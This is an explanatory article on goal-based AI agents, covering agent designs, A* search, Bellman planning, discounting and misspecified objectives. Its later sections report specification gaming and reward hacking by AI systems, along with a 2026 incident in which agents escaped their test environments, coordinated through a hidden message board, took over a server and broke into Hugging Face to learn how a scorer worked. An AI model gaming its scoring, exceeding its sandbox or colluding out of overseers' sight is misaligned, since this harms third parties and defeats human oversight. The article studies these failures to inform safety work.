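# Goal-based AI agents and the risks of planning over future outcomes

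## What a goal-based agent is and how it chooses a plan

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through some kind of sensor and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a warehouse robot or a chess program. A goal-based agent predicts what its possible actions would lead to and chooses a course that reaches a stated goal. For example, when a passenger gives a self-driving car an address, the software works out where each turn would take the car, and the car follows a series of turns that leads to that address.

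Researchers have built goal-based agents since the late 1950s. Later versions route delivery vans, schedule factories and choose moves in games. The term also loosely describes the assistants that companies now build from large language models, which are programs that learn to produce language from enormous quantities of text. Developers can connect these models to email, databases and web browsers.

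Goal-based agents are useful because they work out for themselves how to reach a goal, and this is also where the worry about them starts. The programmer of an ordinary payroll program decides in advance what it will do in each case, but the person who sets up a planner decides only what counts as success. The plan it chooses may injure people, endanger them or violate their rights, even though nobody instructed it to do so. Whether planners need stricter oversight than other software depends on how the planning works and where it can go wrong.

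### Five designs for one delivery

The usual classification of agents comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (1995). It sorts agents by what happens between perceiving and acting. The chapter's running example is an automated taxi, but a self-driving van that has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer across town works just as well.

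Practical agent designs all aim to produce sensible behaviour from a small program, because a table listing the right action for every situation the van could meet would not work. Russell and Norvig explain why. Such a table for chess alone would need about 35^100 entries, a number with 155 digits, and if the world changed in a way the table's author had not foreseen, the agent would have no suitable action to take.

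The simplest kind of agent is the reflex agent, which follows rules such as "if the car in front shows its brake lights, brake". For the delivery, a reflex van would need a rule for each junction, such as turning left at the church and going straight on at the bridge. These rules may work well for one address, but somebody would have to rewrite the rules for turning to reach a different customer. A reflex agent also reacts only to its current sensor readings, which can be too little information. Russell and Norvig point out that when the car ahead is an older model, a single camera image does not always show whether its red lights mean it is braking.

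A model-based reflex agent gets around that difficulty by keeping track of what it cannot currently see. For example, the van stores the previous camera frame, or remembers that a cyclist was in its blind spot two seconds ago. To keep this record up to date, the agent needs to know how the world changes by itself and how its own actions change the world. But it uses this knowledge only to estimate what is going on now, and then still acts by rule.

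The goal-based agent uses the same knowledge to predict the results of its actions. The van can predict that turning left leads to the ring road and then to the customer's district, while turning right leads back to the depot. Given the goal "parcel at the customer's door", it can work out the turnings for itself, and a new address requires only a new goal. When it starts to rain, the van only needs to update how well its brakes work, and every decision that depends on braking changes accordingly. A reflex van would need new versions of many separate rules.

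A goal only divides outcomes into those that reach it and those that do not. Many routes get the parcel there, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. A utility-based agent therefore gives each outcome a score, called its utility, so that it can rank plans that all succeed. Russell and Norvig describe two situations where goals are not enough and scores help. When goals conflict, as speed and safety do, the scores determine how much of one to give up for the other. When no plan is certain to work, the agent can weigh how likely success is against how much it matters. The advantage of using goals alone is that an agent can act as soon as it finds a plan that satisfies them, without comparing it with others.

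Learning, the last of the five, is more an addition to any of the other types than a type of its own. A later edition of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, divides a learning agent into four components. The performance element, which is the whole agent as described so far, chooses the actions. A critic compares the results with a fixed standard, a learning element adjusts how the agent chooses, and a problem generator proposes experiments, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces. In the book's example, a taxi throws its passengers about, earns no tips, and learns that violent manoeuvres reduce its tips. The standard has to be outside the agent, because an agent that could alter it might change it to fit its own behaviour.

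Of the five designs, the two kinds of reflex agent act without considering what their actions will lead to, while the goal-based and utility-based agents plan.

### Why "rule-based" is the wrong name

Some of the literature written for business readers describes goal-based agents quite differently. *What are AI Agents?*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, says they are "also known as rule-based agents". Krishnan's survey *AI Agents* (2025) uses the same phrase and cites AWS in the same paragraph, so it is hardly independent support. IBM's *What is a goal-based agent?* gives a milder version, saying that these agents consider future states but rely on "preprogrammed strategies or decision trees".

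In Russell and Norvig's classification, an agent whose rules lead straight from a situation to an action is a reflex agent, so calling it goal-based is a mistake. They call goal-based choice "fundamentally different" from following such rules because it involves considering the future, whereas a reflex agent's designer has worked out the right action beforehand. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, a critical review of current terminology, goes through the same five designs and puts rules with the reactive agents, and search and planning with the goal-based ones.

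Planners are easy to confuse with reflex agents because planners also contain rules of a sort. A hand-written model of a town consists largely of statements such as "Crossing the bridge takes the van from the north bank to the south bank." This statement describes what crossing does without determining whether the van should cross. An observer also can't always distinguish the two designs from the outside. A designer could run a planner once, store the best turn for every junction, and install the list in a reflex van. That van would drive exactly as the planner would until a road closed and the list became out of date.

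An inspector can learn what a rule-based system will do by reading its hand-written rules. With a planner, the inspector can read the goal and the map and still not know the route, because the planner has not yet run the search that finds it. The distinction also matters in law, because the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to cover software that only executes rules people wrote.

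The same AWS page contains two more errors. AWS says that model-based reflex agents evaluate probable outcomes before deciding, but that is what distinguishes goal-based agents from them. It also says that goal-based agents always choose the most efficient path, but a goal alone can't ensure this, as the courier's deadline will show.

### The parts of a planner

A planning agent can be described in five parts. The current state is the agent's best estimate of its present situation, such as where the van is, how full the tank is and which roads are open. The world model predicts what state will follow from an action. Engineers may write it by hand or let a program learn it from data. The objective is the goal, cost or reward that the agent actually pursues, which may differ from what its designers want. Search is the process of generating possible plans and comparing their predicted outcomes.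 The planning horizon is how far into the future the agent considers outcomes when choosing a plan.

The plan depends on how the state and the model represent the world, because anything the state leaves out cannot affect it. *Intelligent Agents* orders the possible representations by how much they can express. In the simplest, a state is just a name, such as the city the van is in. In a richer one, it is a list of attributes with values, such as position, fuel and change for the toll. The richest describes objects and the relations between them. The book gives the example of a truck reversing into the drive of a dairy farm while a loose cow blocks its way. A planner whose states are only place names cannot represent the cow at all, and a list of attributes written in advance is unlikely to have one for this situation. However, richer representations also make reasoning and learning harder.

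### Three routes and a deadline

Suppose the customer must receive the parcel within 35 minutes, and the van can take one of three routes. Route A takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 24 minutes and runs past a school. Route C usually takes 20 minutes, but one time in ten it takes 90.

| Route | Journey time | Arrives within 35 minutes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes | always | 30 minutes |
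| B, past a school | 24 minutes | always | 24 minutes |
| C | 20 minutes, or 90 one time in ten | nine times in ten | 27 minutes |

A goal-based van applies a yes-or-no test of whether the parcel arrives in time. Routes A and B both pass, so the van takes whichever its search finds first. Route C has a nine-in-ten chance of arriving in time, so it fails if the goal requires certainty and passes if a nine-in-ten chance is enough. Somebody has to decide which standard applies, because "deliver within 35 minutes" doesn't specify one.

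A utility-based van that minimises expected time can rank all three routes. Expected time is the average of the possible times, each weighted by its probability. For route C, this is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 27 minutes. Route B ranks first, with an expected time of 24 minutes.

This result depends on minimising the average. A van that chose by the most common journey time would take route C, at 20 minutes. One that minimised the worst case would take B again, and one that maximised the chance of arriving on time would again face a tie between A and B. None of these is the only correct way to define being quick, and the engineer who writes the objective chooses among them, even if it doesn't feel like a choice. The table includes the school because a human reader would want to know about it, but the school isn't part of the calculation, so it doesn't affect which route the van takes.

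### Where the method came from

Three routes are easy to compare by hand, but real towns offer many more. A grid of streets ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners. Most research on planning has been about how to find a good plan without examining every possible one.

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell, Shaw, and Simon, 1958) describes an early goal-based program, the General Problem Solver. The user gave the program a goal. The program compared the goal with the present situation, looked for a step that would narrow the difference, and made meeting the conditions for that step a new, smaller goal. It was general because it used the same procedure for different problems.

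Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described STRIPS, a planning program they developed at the Stanford Research Institute. It represented the world as a collection of logical statements, and actions as operators that change which statements are true. Loading a parcel, for instance, is possible if the parcel and the van are both at the depot, and it makes "the parcel is in the van" true and "the parcel is at the depot" false. Given an initial model of the world, the program searched for a sequence of operators leading to a model in which it could prove the goal. In a later retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson trace part of the design to the General Problem Solver, whose tradition Fikes had absorbed at Carnegie Mellon, and recall that research on automatic planning concentrated for many years on the STRIPS way of stating the problem.

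Nils Nilsson had by then worked at the same institute on the narrower problem of finding the shortest path through a network. The method he developed with two colleagues is still the standard example of a search that is both efficient and reliable.

### A* on a small map

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) presented a method called A* (pronounced "A star") in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. They saw two kinds of existing method. Mathematicians had procedures that always found a minimum-cost path, but gave little attention to how much computing this required. Builders of practical programs used special knowledge of the problem to reduce computation, but generally could not guarantee a minimum-cost path. A* uses such knowledge and still guarantees a minimum-cost path.

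The method works through the network one junction at a time. For each junction n that it has reached but not yet explored, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest way found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come from n to the goal. So f(n) estimates the cost of a whole journey that goes through n. A* always explores the junction with the smallest f, meaning that it looks at the roads leading out of it and calculates f for the junctions at their far ends. If it finds a cheaper way to a junction it has met before, it lowers the figure. It stops when the junction with the smallest f is the goal itself.

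For road journeys, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael suggest the straight-line distance as the estimate h, because no road between two places can be shorter. Suppose the van can leave the depot by three roads. The first leads 3 km to Mill and then 9 km to the customer. The second leads 5 km to Quay and then 6 km to the customer. The third leads 3 km in the wrong direction to Hill and then 12 km to the customer. In a straight line, the customer is 6 km from Mill, 5 km from Quay and 11 km from Hill.

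| Junction explored | Junctions waiting, with f = g + h |
|---|---|
| Depot | Mill 3 + 6 = 9; Quay 5 + 5 = 10; Hill 3 + 11 = 14 |
| Mill | Quay 10; Customer 12 + 0 = 12; Hill 14 |
| Quay | Customer 11 + 0 = 11; Hill 14 |
| Customer: stop | Hill 14 |

After exploring Mill, A* has a complete route to the customer, 12 km long. It keeps searching because Quay's figure of 10 means a route through Quay could be shorter, and it finds one of 11 km. Hill's figure is 14, so no route through Hill can be shorter than 14 km, and A* finishes without exploring the road beyond Hill. This saves almost no work on a map with three junctions, but on a national road network it lets A* skip most of the roads.

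Hart, Nilsson and Raphael prove that A* finds the lowest-cost path, if any path exists, when the estimate h never exceeds the true remaining cost and every road costs at least some fixed positive amount δ.

The condition that h never overestimates the remaining cost guarantees that A* returns the cheapest route. Suppose A* is about to return a route that is not the cheapest. Some junction on the cheapest route must then still be waiting to be explored, and the search must have reached it by the cheapest way. Because h does not overestimate the cost from that junction, its f is at most the cost of the cheapest route, and therefore lower than the cost of the route A* is about to return. A* always takes the smallest f, so it would have explored that junction first. If h can overestimate, A* may miss the cheapest route. For example, if the estimate for Quay were 8 km instead of 5, when only 6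 km remain, Quay's f would be 13, and A* would stop at the 12 km route through Mill without finding the shorter one.

The condition on δ ensures that the search ends. If roads could be arbitrarily short, the algorithm might follow an endless chain of ever shorter ones. A minimum length limits how many roads out from the depot it needs to search. On the little map, no road is shorter than 3 km and the best route is 11 km, so A* would never explore a junction more than three roads from the depot.

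Setting h to zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, and A* still finds the cheapest route, but on this map it would also have to explore Hill. Better estimates reduce the work. The paper also proves, under what it calls mild assumptions, that A* examines the smallest number of junctions needed to guarantee the result.

The theorem guarantees only that the plan is cheapest according to the costs on the map. If the map doesn't show that a road is closed, or assigns no cost to driving past a school, the proof still holds but the van can take the wrong route.

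### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

A* assumes that the van knows where each road leads and how long it is. Route C is not like that, and neither are most real decisions. (In board games there is another complication, in that an opponent chooses every other move.) The general tool for choosing under uncertainty is an equation that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

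V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here s is the state the agent is in, a is an action it can take there, and s′ (read "s prime") is a state that may follow. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, or the penalty if it is negative. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. V(s), the value of a state, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onward if it chooses the best action at every step. Σ means adding up over all the states that may follow, each weighted by its probability, and max means keeping the result for the best action only.

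V appears on both sides because the equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states next to it. One can therefore start at the end of the journey, where the value is known, and work backwards. On the map with Mill and Quay, every action has a single certain result, γ is 1, and the reward for each road is minus its length. The value of the depot is −11, which agrees with A*.

Suppose the delay on route C comes from a lifting bridge that the van reaches after 8 minutes. Nine times in ten the bridge is down and the rest of the trip takes 12 minutes. One time in ten it has just gone up for a slow convoy of ships, and the rest takes 82 minutes. The expected time from the depot (lower is better) is 8 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 82 = 27 minutes, as in the earlier table.

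An agent that chooses in this way can choose well and still get a bad result. Russell and Norvig distinguish rationality from omniscience with the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is crushed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was reasonable because he could not have foreseen the door. They add that a man who crosses without looking does not have the same excuse, because looking was one of his options and a rational agent would have taken it. So a bad result does not by itself prove that the planner was faulty. That depends on what the planner could have predicted and what it could have found out.

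### Discounting and the horizon

The factor γ has a larger influence on behaviour than its modest place in the equation suggests. A reward one step away counts in proportion to γ, a reward two steps away in proportion to γ², and so on. If an agent were to receive one unit of reward now and at every step for ever, the total would be

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is the same as the total from 1/(1 − γ) steps without any discounting. For this reason engineers speak of an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ at 0.9 it is 10 steps, and with γ at 0.99 it is 100. There is another way to see it. Suppose that at every step there were a chance of 1 − γ that the whole business came to an end. The agent could then expect to go on for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and it would weigh the future in just the same proportions.

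A change in the second decimal place of the discount factor γ can reverse an agent's decision. With γ at 0.99, an agent counts a loss of 1,000 units 100 steps ahead as a loss of about 366 units now. With γ at 0.9, it counts the same loss as less than 0.03 units, so almost any immediate gain would outweigh it.

Consequences beyond the horizon still count in the sum, and a large enough one will matter even if it is far beyond. The horizon is measured in steps, and the designer decides how long a step lasts. With a γ of 0.99, an agent that decides once a second has a horizon of under two minutes, while one that decides once a day has a horizon of more than three months. Some planners have no discount factor and stop at a fixed number of steps, so they ignore anything that happens later.

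### Replanning

Replanning means making a new plan from the current state, either after every step or when something unexpected happens. Russell and Norvig give the dung beetle as an example of an agent that does not replan. The beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away while the beetle is carrying it, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

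A van that replans does better at the bridge. Suppose there is a side road just before the bridge, and the customer is 25 minutes away by that road. When the van arrives and finds the bridge up, it compares 82 more minutes by the bridge with 25 by the side road. It takes the side road and delivers in 33 minutes in total, within the deadline.

The agent's choice at the depot can depend on whether it accounts for being able to change course later. A planner that only reacts to trouble leaves the side road out of its calculation when it sets out. It compares 27 minutes for route C with 24 for route B, and takes B, past the school. A planner that solves the Bellman equation for the map with the side road on it counts in advance what it could do at the bridge. Its expected time on route C is 8 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 25 = 21.3 minutes, so it takes C.

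Replanning takes time, and *Intelligent Agents* notes that in an environment that changes by itself, an agent that has not yet decided has in effect decided to do nothing. The other cars keep moving while the taxi calculates. Many controllers therefore plan only a short way ahead, carry out the first step, then observe again and replan. This keeps their plans up to date but limits how far ahead they look. Replanning also corrects only errors about the state of the world. If the objective was wrong, the new plan will pursue the same wrong objective from a more accurate starting point.

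### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. In AWS's account, which is typical, the user gives an instruction, and the agent breaks it into smaller tasks, gathers information, carries out the tasks, checks whether it has reached the goal, and adds further tasks if it has not. Botti argues that the fashionable term "agentic AI" mostly relabels an idea that researchers settled in the 1990s. He sees a language model as one more technique an agent can use to get from perception to action, alongside planning algorithms and pattern recognition.

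The fit is good up to a point. If a user asks such an agent to get a parcel to a clinic by three o'clock, its current state is the text in its input: the request, the conversation so far, and the results its tools have returned. Its actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for example to look up travel times or book a courier. If the booking fails, the error message becomes part of the text and the agent tries another firm, which is effectively replanning.

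The other parts are harder to locate. No programmer writes down an objective for the task the way an engineer writes "minimise expected minutes". The goal comes partly from the prompt, which contains instructions from the user and the company that runs the service, and partly from training, which has given the model tendencies to do some things and avoid others. Nobody can directly read how these combine. The world model is whatever the network has absorbed about couriers, clinics and traffic. The model may write out its plan as text that a person can read, or hold it inside the network, where a person cannot simply look it up. Even a written plan may not match the calculation that produces the next action. The horizon depends on how long the developer lets the loop run and how much earlier text the model can still take into account.

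Developers can also build hybrids. AWS mentions classical planning algorithms as one way to supply the planning component, so a language model might translate a request into a formal goal and pass it to a planner descended from STRIPS. Developers can then inspect the search, and the risk shifts to the translation, where the model may misstate the goal. Krishnan observes that practical systems often combine several of the textbook agent types, which seems especially true of language models. The same model may answer one question almost by reflex and plan the next in several stages. How well it plans has to be measured, and the results change with each generation of models.

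In the textbook scheme, the agent can change its plan, but its goal stays fixed. AWS's developer guidance on an agent's core modules also allows the agent to reorder its goals or generate new ones based on what it perceives. Such an agent may end up pursuing a goal that the person who approved the original one never approved. The guidance also includes implicit goals, such as "maximize user engagement."

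### What counts as harm

Harm to health here means physical or mental injury or illness. Harm to safety means exposing people to a danger they would not otherwise face, even if no one is hurt, as when a van speeds past the school while children are leaving. Harm to rights means interfering with what people are entitled to, such as privacy, equal treatment or fair conditions at work. A routing system can do this without physically injuring anyone, for example by recording a driver's every stop or refusing deliveries to a district because parcels there take longer. The people harmed need not be the agent's users or know that a planner was involved.

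## When the stated goal leaves something out

The courier van drove past the school because route B took 24 minutes and the objective measured only travel time. A planner compares plans only by what its objective measures, so it will give up any amount of anything else for any gain in what is measured. If route B had taken 26.9 minutes and route C 27, the van would still have driven past the school to save six seconds.

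Such an omission is much worse in a program that searches for the best option. A van that picked one of the three routes at random would pass the school on about a third of its trips, while the planner passes it on every trip. A bigger map would give the planner more chances to find a route that is quick because it cuts through something people care about.

### Putting a price on the school

Suppose the engineer repairs the objective by adding a 10-minute penalty to any route that passes a school. Route B now counts as 34 minutes, compared with 30 for route A and 27 for route C, so the van takes C. One delivery in ten then takes 90 minutes and arrives 55 minutes late.

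The objective counts those 90 minutes only as time, and multiplies them by 0.1 because the delay is rare. It leaves out what the customer loses when the parcel is late, which may be nothing for a book but a great deal for insulin. If the engineer also adds a 60-minute penalty for a late arrival, route C's expected total rises to 27 + 0.1 × 60 = 33, and the van changes routes again.

| Objective | Route A | Route B | Route C | The van takes |
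|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minutes | 30 | 24 | 27 | B |
| Plus 10 for passing a school | 30 | 34 | 27 | C |
| Plus 60 for arriving late | 30 | 34 | 33 | A |

Each correction was reasonable, but each moved the van to a route that nobody had checked for other problems. Nobody has yet checked what lies along route A. The size of the penalty also matters, because with only 2 minutes added for the school, route B would total 26 minutes and the van would still take it. The same problem arises when companies set delivery-time targets for human drivers.

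### A model of the missing attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when omitting something from an objective does more harm than the optimisation does good. Their model has a person, a machine and a world with several attributes that the person cares about. In their example of a website that ranks posts, the four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being.

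The model makes four main assumptions:

- The person's utility U goes up whenever any attribute goes up.
- Resources are limited, so a constraint, written C(s) ≤ 0, rules out states with too much of everything. Every attribute uses up some of the available room.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The person can act only through the machine, and gives it a proxy objective that depends on J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The machine then raises the proxy little by little, as far as the constraint allows.

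The first result is that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the process had settled with some unmentioned attribute, such as diversity, still above its floor. The machine could then lower diversity slightly and use the room this frees to raise revenue. The proxy would go up, so the process hadn't settled.

In the website example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the person's utility as the sum of the four attributes and cap the sum of the attributes' squares at 100 to represent users' limited attention. The proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. The starting values below are illustrative, with a floor of zero for each attribute.

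| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, so a company that checked its results partway would have good reason to be pleased. The proxy then keeps improving while the true utility falls below where it started.

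According to the second theorem, under a condition on utility and resources, the person's utility ends below any given level if an attribute the proxy leaves out can fall low enough. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes. Loosely, the condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. It typically holds because of diminishing returns, since each extra unit of revenue is worth less while further losses of well-being continue to do harm. Conversely, when the condition fails, there is some proxy and some way of optimising it that avoids such a loss.

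These are strong assumptions, and the van doesn't meet all of them. It chooses among three routes once and then stops, whereas the machine in the model keeps optimising without limit and nobody corrects it. The model's objective also always rewards more, while a goal such as "deliver within 35 minutes" is satisfied once the parcel arrives. The theorem therefore shows that early success with an incomplete objective is poor evidence about what a more powerful optimiser will do with the same one, but not that every incomplete objective does harm in practice.

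### Updating the objective and limiting the impact

The paper derives two remedies from the same model. The first is to stop the machine from changing any attribute that its objective leaves out. If diversity and well-being stay unchanged, any gain in the proxy is a gain for the person. But the machine must then protect many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do reliably. Penalizing a planner for its impact is one attempt to do this.

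The second remedy is to let the person step in at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the machine off. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the machine might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. The best policy would then be to switch it off at the start and gain nothing. The remedy works if the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up an attribute the proxy omits only to get more of one the proxy includes.

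The person should then put into the proxy the attributes that matter most at the moment. The paper measures this by sensitivity, which for attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or how much utility one gains per unit of room used. In the website example this is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attribute has the highest sensitivity. At the start that is revenue, with a sensitivity of 0.5, against 0.07 for well-being. Raising revenue at the expense of well-being is therefore worthwhile at first. When all four attributes stand at 5 their sensitivities are equal, no choice of proxy promises a further gain, and the person should stop. In this example that is also the best possible state.

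In general, updating alone guarantees improvement but not the best outcome. Combining the two remedies reaches the best outcome if, at each step, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes and the machine does not change the others.

The guarantee holds only if the machine works slowly enough that it changes the world little between checks, and if it does not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective or switch it off. An engineer who checks the courier's routes every morning easily meets the first requirement, but OpenAI did not meet it in July 2026.

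### Side effects and specification gaming

A side effect is a change that the plan causes but the objective neither rewards nor penalises. For example, the van delivers the parcel on time, as its designers wanted, but endangers children outside the school.

Specification gaming is different because the task itself goes undone. Suppose the company records a delivery when somebody scans the parcel, and sets "scanned within 35 minutes" as the objective. A planner that can operate the scanner could scan the parcel at the depot and leave it there. It would get a perfect score without delivering anything to the customer. Adding a penalty for schools wouldn't fix this, so the engineer would have to change how the company measures delivery.

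In a well-known early case, published in 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, and still scored about 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race. The researchers had used the score as a stand-in for racing well, which would have been fine in most games.

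Researchers usually call this reward hacking when it happens in systems that learn by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In a more recent example, chess agents tampered with the game instead of winning it.

### How often language models do it

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of research-engineering tasks but in fewer than 1% on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested the difference was partly because the model could read the scoring code for the research-engineering tasks.

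It is often hard to judge whether a run counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the problem by altering coding tasks so that the automatic tests contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can pass, so every pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of these tasks. The rate would be lower on ordinary work, where an honest solution is usually possible.

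According to a machine-written summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covers February and March, at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more were not genuine successes.

In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI described how training can produce this behaviour. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received the full reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Another agent had to make a post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time there and also received a reward. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that both cheating and this kind of probing had increased during the training that led to the model behind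 most of the July incident.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their isolated environments, and in July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody directed the agents' individual steps.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets software with a known weakness and must build a working attack. The agent proves the attack worked by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

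The trouble began in training, when agents received tasks they couldn't complete. On 8 May an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents. It spent a long time looking for a workaround, and tried and failed to misuse an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent, which needed a file it couldn't reach, left a note on that server asking other agents to upload it. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, and the server became a message board. Later that month, some agents reached the internet through the server. An internal team saw some of this at the time.

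In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity made the server fail on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the people leading its response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

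The agents rebuilt the board the next day. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

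OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the staff could have switched the machine off on 27 June but did not, and by July the agents were working much faster than anyone was checking their work.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the prescribed way. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack. But a paper describing ExploitGym led them to expect that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained that way. Hundreds then worked on ways to replace the target software, alter their records or interfere with the scoring. They broke into Hugging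 Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

The agents were trying to get around a check that didn't exist. According to METR, OpenAI had never built it into its version of the test, so the agents could simply have submitted their flags and passed.

OpenAI's account of the motive is simpler. It reports that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and it treats the break-in as an attempt to steal answers. The two accounts may partly describe different moments, since on 8 July, before the attack, agents were asking for public material about the tests. But an agent that could already produce its flag had little reason to steal one, and METR's account of the attack has more detailed support because its investigators read what the agents wrote to each other and to themselves.

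METR's evidence has limits too. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine, agreed with METR on seven questions for them to answer, and could remove confidential details from their report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It had about 1,300 transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full, so it relied heavily on AI programs that it describes as often unreliable. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what caused its actions. The agreed questions did not cover how training had led to the behaviour, and The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of that question after such incidents.

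The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on the incident in September 2026, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It draws on both companies' reports and METR's. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it says that stopping this incident is no evidence that people will be able to stop a more capable system.

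In this incident, getting a pass without building the attack was specification gaming, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect of the attempt. The score counted flags, and harm to another company's servers did not lower it.

### Would a better specification have prevented it?

A natural objection is that these are ordinary bugs caused by bad tests, which can be improved. The economist Daron Acemoglu defends a version of this view in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models will escape human control, and he blames companies for training models on narrow numerical measures such as user approval and test scores. He recommends simpler measures and models built for specific uses.

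OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Removing those tasks would probably have prevented much of the trouble. After the incident, OpenAI tested its models with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, and found that they could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI had the most reason to want that result, but they suggest that clearer instructions and limits make a large difference.

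Acemoglu's remedy fits the incident less well because ExploitGym was already a narrow test with a simple measure, whether the agent produced the flag. Simple measures like this one and the CoastRunners score are easier to check, but they leave out more of the intended goal.

METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway because it would help the group's research and because they tended to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined it. An explicit instruction not to attack other companies might have reduced that number, but the agents already understood that they shouldn't.

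A stricter check might have made things worse. The agents broke into Hugging Face because they expected the scorer to examine how they had obtained the flag, a check that a careful engineer would add. If they had known the scorer would accept any correct flag, they would not have had that reason to break in, but the test would have been worthless. When a planner can act on the system that scores it, stricter rules may give it a reason to tamper with that system.

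Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a more general argument in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), where they compare objectives with contracts. People who draft a contract can't provide for everything that might happen, and neither can people who design an objective. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Incomplete objectives can still be useful, as incomplete contracts are, but somebody has to keep correcting them after the system is running, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy.

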